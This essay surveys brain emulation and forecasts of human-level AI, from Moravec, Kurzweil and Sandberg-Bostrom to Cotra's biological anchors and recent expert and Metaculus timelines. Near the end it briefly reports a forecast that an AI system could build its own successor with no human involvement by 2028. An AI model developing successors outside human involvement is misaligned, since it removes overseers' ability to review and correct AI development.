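An emulated brain could be copied and run faster than a human brain from the start. The economist Robin Hanson explores the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by emulations. An employer could scan one excellent engineer and make a thousand copies that already knew the job. An emulation could spend a morning learning about a project, split into a hundred copies that each did a few hours' work on it, and carry on as one afterwards. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. He thinks the cost of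 running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so employers could choose between one fast worker and many slow ones. He supposes a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a person.

His scenario assumes hardware far better suited to emulation than today's. Each simple human emulation would need 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, so a site the size of Colossus 2 could hold between 50 and 100 of them, compared with a million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Even if event-driven methods cut the 360-fold delay from reading memory by a factor of 100, the emulations would run nearly four times slower than a brain. With today's chips, 100 emulated engineers would therefore do the work of about 30 real ones, or more if they worked around the clock, at a very high cost.

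Improving an emulation would also be harder than improving a trained network. Copying a brain is appealing largely because nobody has to understand how it thinks, but that lack of understanding makes it hard to redesign. The designers of a trained network can add layers, change the training and start again. An emulation retrained from random synapses would lose the skills that made the brain worth copying. Hanson therefore expects only modest adjustments at first. For instance, researchers might vary the simulated neuromodulators, keep any version that did better and restore the original when a change went wrong.

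Emulated AI researchers could set off Good's loop without redesigning the emulations, though. They could work on improving artificial networks instead, as living researchers do now. They would have to wait for the same training runs as living researchers do, and would compete with those runs for chips.

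## Forecasts of when, and how earlier ones turned out

Since at least the 1970s, people have used comparisons with the brain to forecast when human-level machines will arrive. They usually estimate how much computation a brain does, extend the trend in computer prices, and find the year in which that much computing power becomes affordable. Some of the forecast dates have passed or nearly passed.

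### Reading a date off the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated from the retina that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extending the trend put a $1,000 computer with the required capacity in the 2020s.

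Computers reached the forecast arithmetic speed for the price roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale for $999 in January 2025 and does about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and more than 10¹⁴ at lower precision. A thousand dollars in 1998 is worth about two thousand today, so the same budget would also cover the rest of the computer.

Memory grew more slowly than speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory and speed to keep growing together as they had throughout the history of computing. The card has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of what he allowed.

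Moravec also wrongly doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" available. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single model, because they can sell its work to millions of customers at once. He had foreseen part of the reason, predicting that large computers "at the factory" would do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

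His 1998 date was one of a series he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he put the requirement at 10¹² operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of that speed in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. He later raised it to 10¹⁴, and in 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to meet it in about 2030.

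These forecasts were quite accurate about hardware. ASCI Red, an American supercomputer, passed 10¹² operations a second in 1996, slightly earlier than he had predicted in the late 1970s. But over 25 years, his estimate of the computing power a machine would need rose a hundredfold, and his forecast date became more than 40 years later.

Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by 2019, and he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which means convincing human judges that it is a person. The hardware date was wrong, as the RTX 5080 is still about 360 times too slow at 32 bits and roughly 100 times too slow at 16 bits.

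Kurzweil has kept to his 2029 date, which is still open, and has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The bet's rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. The conversations lasted only five minutes, so the result makes his forecast more plausible but would not win him the bet. If he does win, his date will have been right even though the hardware forecast behind it was off by a factor of a hundred or more.

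Kurzweil's dates for copying brains look much worse, because there is still no faithful model of even a worm. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected scientists to have working models of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s and gave the end of the 2030s as a conservative date for uploading a person.

At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". His Blue Brain Project in Lausanne had built a detailed simulation of a small column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and he expected faster supercomputers to make much larger models possible. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project for funding in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest, partly over the project's scientific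 aims, and its leadership then changed. The project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases, software and computing services but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, published in 2015, was a reconstruction of about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

### When the hardware for emulation would be affordable

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a brain at each level of detail. They did not forecast when someone would do it. They used two price trends, in which the computation a dollar bought grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

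| Level of detail | FLOP/s required | Faster trend | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

A billion-dollar project could start 11 years earlier on the faster trend or 19 years earlier on the slower one. A tenfold error in the estimated requirements moves a date by only 3.7 years on the faster trend or 6.4 years on the slower one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models were detailed enough.

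The faster trend has already failed. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019 and nearly 10²⁰ by now. A server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips costs roughly half a million dollars, so $1 million actually buys 16 chips and about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16 bits. That exceeds the slower trend's figure of about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 2026, but only because the chips have circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, which are little use for simulating neurons. Without those circuits, each chip does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and $1 million buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, so even the slower trend was a little optimistic for simulating neurons.

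The roadmap also forecast that by 2019, $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of memory, enough for a spiking network. At 2019 prices of very roughly $4 a gigabyte, that much working memory would have cost over $30 million.

### An argument for no singularity this century

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, predicted a much later date in a 2015 blog post. He argued that earlier forecasters had greatly oversimplified neurons. In his model, each neuron resembles a small convolutional network, the kind of program then used to recognise images, because its dendrites filter and combine signals before the cell fires. He estimated the brain's computing power at a minimum of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the cerebellum.

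Dettmers measured progress with HPCG, a supercomputer benchmark that depends heavily on how fast a machine moves data. The leading machine he considered, China's Tianhe-2, managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on it. Reaching 10²¹ would take about 21 doublings:

- at the fastest rate he considered, by 2037
- at 1.8 years per doubling, by 2053
- at three years per doubling, by 2078.

He preferred the slowest rate because the links between computers were improving slowly, and he thought a date after 2100 might be roughly right. He therefore considered runaway progress driven by machines more intelligent than people, known as a technological singularity, unlikely this century.

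The forecast has held up well by his own measure. El Capitan scored 1.7 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG in 2025, 30 times Tianhe-2's score, which implies a doubling about every two years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach 10²¹ in the late 2050s.

But Dettmers chose the wrong measure for AI. He believed that HPCG overstated how fast machines could train artificial networks, because the chips would be waiting for data. Engineers found ways to avoid this. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, about 16,000 H100 chips each sustained around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The total is about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly 400 times El Capitan's HPCG score.

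Dettmers also called it "rather naïve" to think that general intelligence could need much less computation than the brain uses. By his estimate, the human brain does about a million times as much computation per second as one H100 chip can. Yet a few such chips can run a language model that writes competent essays and programs. The brain's total is therefore a poor guide to what particular abilities require, though this doesn't prove that such a machine could match people at everything. Most of the century remains, so his main forecast may still be right for other reasons.

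### Biological anchors

The forecasts above mostly leave out the computation needed for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that focused on it. She estimated when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has four steps.

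The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra compared this amount with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be a good guide.

| Anchor | What the training resembles | Rough total FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁴ before adjustment | 5% |
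| Short horizon | training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | training a network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | the same brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long horizon | the same brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | everything that nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

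The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. The evolution estimate multiplies about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the combined computation of all animals alive at an average moment, by a billion years (about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds).

The three horizon anchors depend on how long the system must act before it learns how well it did. Their totals are roughly

FLOP per second of experience × seconds before feedback × number of training samples

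A network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 3 × 10¹⁴ training samples, assuming one sample per parameter. If feedback on each sample arrives after 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. The total rises to about 10³⁵ if feedback takes eight hours and about 10³⁸ if it takes a year. These are round numbers, and Cotra spread the probability for each anchor over many powers of ten.

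In the second step, better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. In the third, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. In the fourth, developers spend more. Cotra assumed a budget of $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the American economy.

As an example of how the steps combine, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 would fall about a thousandfold by 2045, to 10³², if better algorithms halved it every two and a half years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and would buy 10²⁰ by 2045. Ten doublings would raise the budget to about $1 trillion, enough to buy the required 10³² FLOP. The limit on spending delays this by a few years. Cotra repeated the calculation across all the anchors and got an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

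### Passing the lifetime mark

The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers have already passed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that runs for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 60% of that. GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, both exceeded the total, but neither could do everything an adult can. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or 20 times the lifetime total, and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, or 500 times.

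The simple version of this anchor fails even with a higher estimate for the brain. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training exceeded that too. So performing as much computation as a growing brain is not enough, at least with the algorithms and data that developers used.

Cotra expected this, so she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and raised its requirement by several powers of ten, partly because a newborn's brain is not a blank network. But GPT-4 could pass many professional exams, and a model trained with a ten-thousandth as much computation could not have done so. The lifetime total may therefore be a fair guide to when broadly useful systems appear, though they clearly don't match people at that point.

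Training runs are still far smaller than the larger anchors. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 240 times the compute it actually used. That is about a thousandth of the short-horizon total. If a system fully matches people within the next few years, most of Cotra's anchors will have been much too high.

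### Does the brain's total tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021). He argued that brains and artificial networks use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs. The right design might need far less computation than a brain, while the wrong one could use as much as evolution did and still fail. He also pointed to an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away, which fits the forecasts Moravec made in 1998, Kurzweil in 1999 and Cotra in 2020.

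Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were most useful as a loose upper limit. He argued that developers who could afford as much computation as evolution used would have a reasonable chance of success even without a brilliant new idea, and that any such idea would only bring the date forward. The answer is sensible, but it depends on developers being able to search for designs about as well as evolution did. It also gives up much of the claim to know the most likely year, because an upper limit of 10⁴¹ is compatible with almost any date this century.

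Cotra's later revisions support Yudkowsky on this narrower point, because she started from the anchors but revised her forecast mostly in response to evidence about AI systems. In August 2022 she moved her even-odds date from about 2050 to about 2040. She had watched language models learn to write code with short-horizon training, and had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation. No new measurement of the brain prompted the change. In a published discussion in November 2023, she put the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs 13 years away, in about 2036.

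### Current forecasts for emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, returned to the subject with a model that included more than hardware. An emulation arrives when three things are all ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The program draws each date at random from a range that Sandberg considered plausible, and repeats this 100,000 times. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years of 2014 and takes ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a much wider spread. The hardware date depends on the level of detail needed, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a price trend that eventually levels off. The emulation arrives at the latest of the three dates, so a run that gives 2050 for hardware, 2037 for scanning and 2060 for neuroscience puts it in 2060.

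Emulation arrived before 2040 in only 2.4% of the successful runs, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three-quarters. These figures apply only if emulation ever arrives. Hardware never became good enough in about a fifth of the runs, and Sandberg assumed throughout that the scientific problem has a solution.

The results depend heavily on Sandberg's inputs, and he calls the model largely a combination of his own guesses. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the chance of arrival before 2040 rose to 10% and hardware never became good enough in 51% of runs. The model is mainly useful for showing how the amount of warning people get depends on which requirement is met last. If it is hardware, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals first. But if neuroscience comes last, computers will already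 be powerful enough, and a breakthrough could quickly lead to large numbers of emulations.

Schons, who expects a human emulation within "the next few decades", also gives more specific dates, which depend on each stage succeeding:

| Animal | Date for a convincing emulation | Cost | Possible extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | three to eight years from now | about $100 million | not given |
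| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

He calls these dates optimistic. With the extra delay, the human emulation would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would contain nobody's memories.

Eon Systems, the company that gave the fly model a body, aims to emulate a mouse within two years. This is much harder to believe. An American government programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports an estimate that the complete wiring diagram will take another 10 to 15 years. Schons thinks five years would be enough with new methods, but a wiring diagram is only one part of an emulation. Eon could still build something within two years that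 controls a virtual mouse. To count as an emulation, its behaviour would have to come from a mouse's measured wiring, with little help from programs trained to imitate the animal.

### Could emulation arrive before advanced AI?

If trained AI reaches the human level first, it could also help with emulation. Schons doubts this would speed things up very much, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on each other, and many of them involve handling tissue. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, goes through the steps on the assumption that AGI arrives tomorrow and takes over all the design and analysis:

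1. Learning how neurons change over time takes 3 to 12 months. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
2. Testing the method on at least one mouse takes two to four months.
3. Preparing and scanning a human brain takes another two to four months.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take between 7 and 20 months. Scanning a human brain within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would require about 64,000. Nobody yet makes these microscopes in such numbers. The memo therefore predicts that emulation will arrive after AGI, probably years after.

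The calculations are rough and, according to the memo, relied heavily on an AI model. The timetable also leaves little time for failure. If a scan of a human brain missed an important molecule, the researchers could not scan that brain again, because scanning destroys it. Even so, it seems fairly safe to expect trained AI to arrive before emulation. For emulation to come first, trained AI would have to stall for decades, or somebody would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on scanning brains.

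### Current forecasts for trained AI

Forecasts for trained AI come from several groups, and each group uses its own finish line.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. It published the latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and nearly 2,000 people have answered each of its main questions on general AI. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its own models of AI progress.

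| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | one system passes a text-only Turing test, does well on two language and mathematics tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures (April 2026) | AI fully automates coding at a leading AI company | about 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2030 (his colleague Eli Lifland) |
| Metaculus, "general" AI (July 2026) | one system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on exam and programming tests | October 2032 |
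| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The experts as a group therefore give roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. They would give it an even chance only by some later year.

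People at the AI companies tend to give earlier dates, though for different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. Their access to unreleased systems is a reason to take them seriously, but companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

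Most of these forecasts have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts' respondents moved the date for tasks from 2060 to 2047. In 2020 the Metaculus forecast put general AI about half a century away. AI Futures is a partial exception. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved its forecasts several years later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again after faster progress on long software tasks.

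### Definitions and evidence

The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. AI Impacts put its two questions to the same pool of researchers in the same year. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, because an occupation consists of tasks, but the middle dates for the two are 69 years apart. Respondents may picture judges and nurses when asked about occupations, and problems on a screen when asked about tasks. At least one date must be badly wrong, so neither is a reliable forecast of a particular year.

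Definitions also explain much of the gap between the forecasts from AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute. AI could automate coding at one company in 2028 and still do worse than most lawyers and managers in 2040. The institute also counts AGI as having arrived only when most of its panel agrees that it has, and that agreement could take time.

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about timing. In the November 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and the economist Ege Erdil's was 40. Kokotajlo expected larger models, trained to act on their own, to start automating AI research soon. Erdil thought that new obstacles would keep appearing as developers removed the old ones. They had read much the same papers but disagreed about how far to trust a trend.

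METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, AI would reach a working year in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, AI would get there in spring 2030. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of half might add three or four doublings, or one to two years.

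So even large changes in these assumptions move the date by only a few years. The date would slip to 2050 or later only if the trend slowed sharply or if success on software tasks with clear goals didn't carry over to most other work. Both are possible, but feedback from AI research could also speed the trend up, though its strength is uncertain.

Past surveys give mixed evidence on whether skill at one task carries over to another. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, and to beat the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 34 years, around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best student scored 90. No robot on sale can yet fold a mixed pile of laundry as quickly and reliably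 as a shop assistant.
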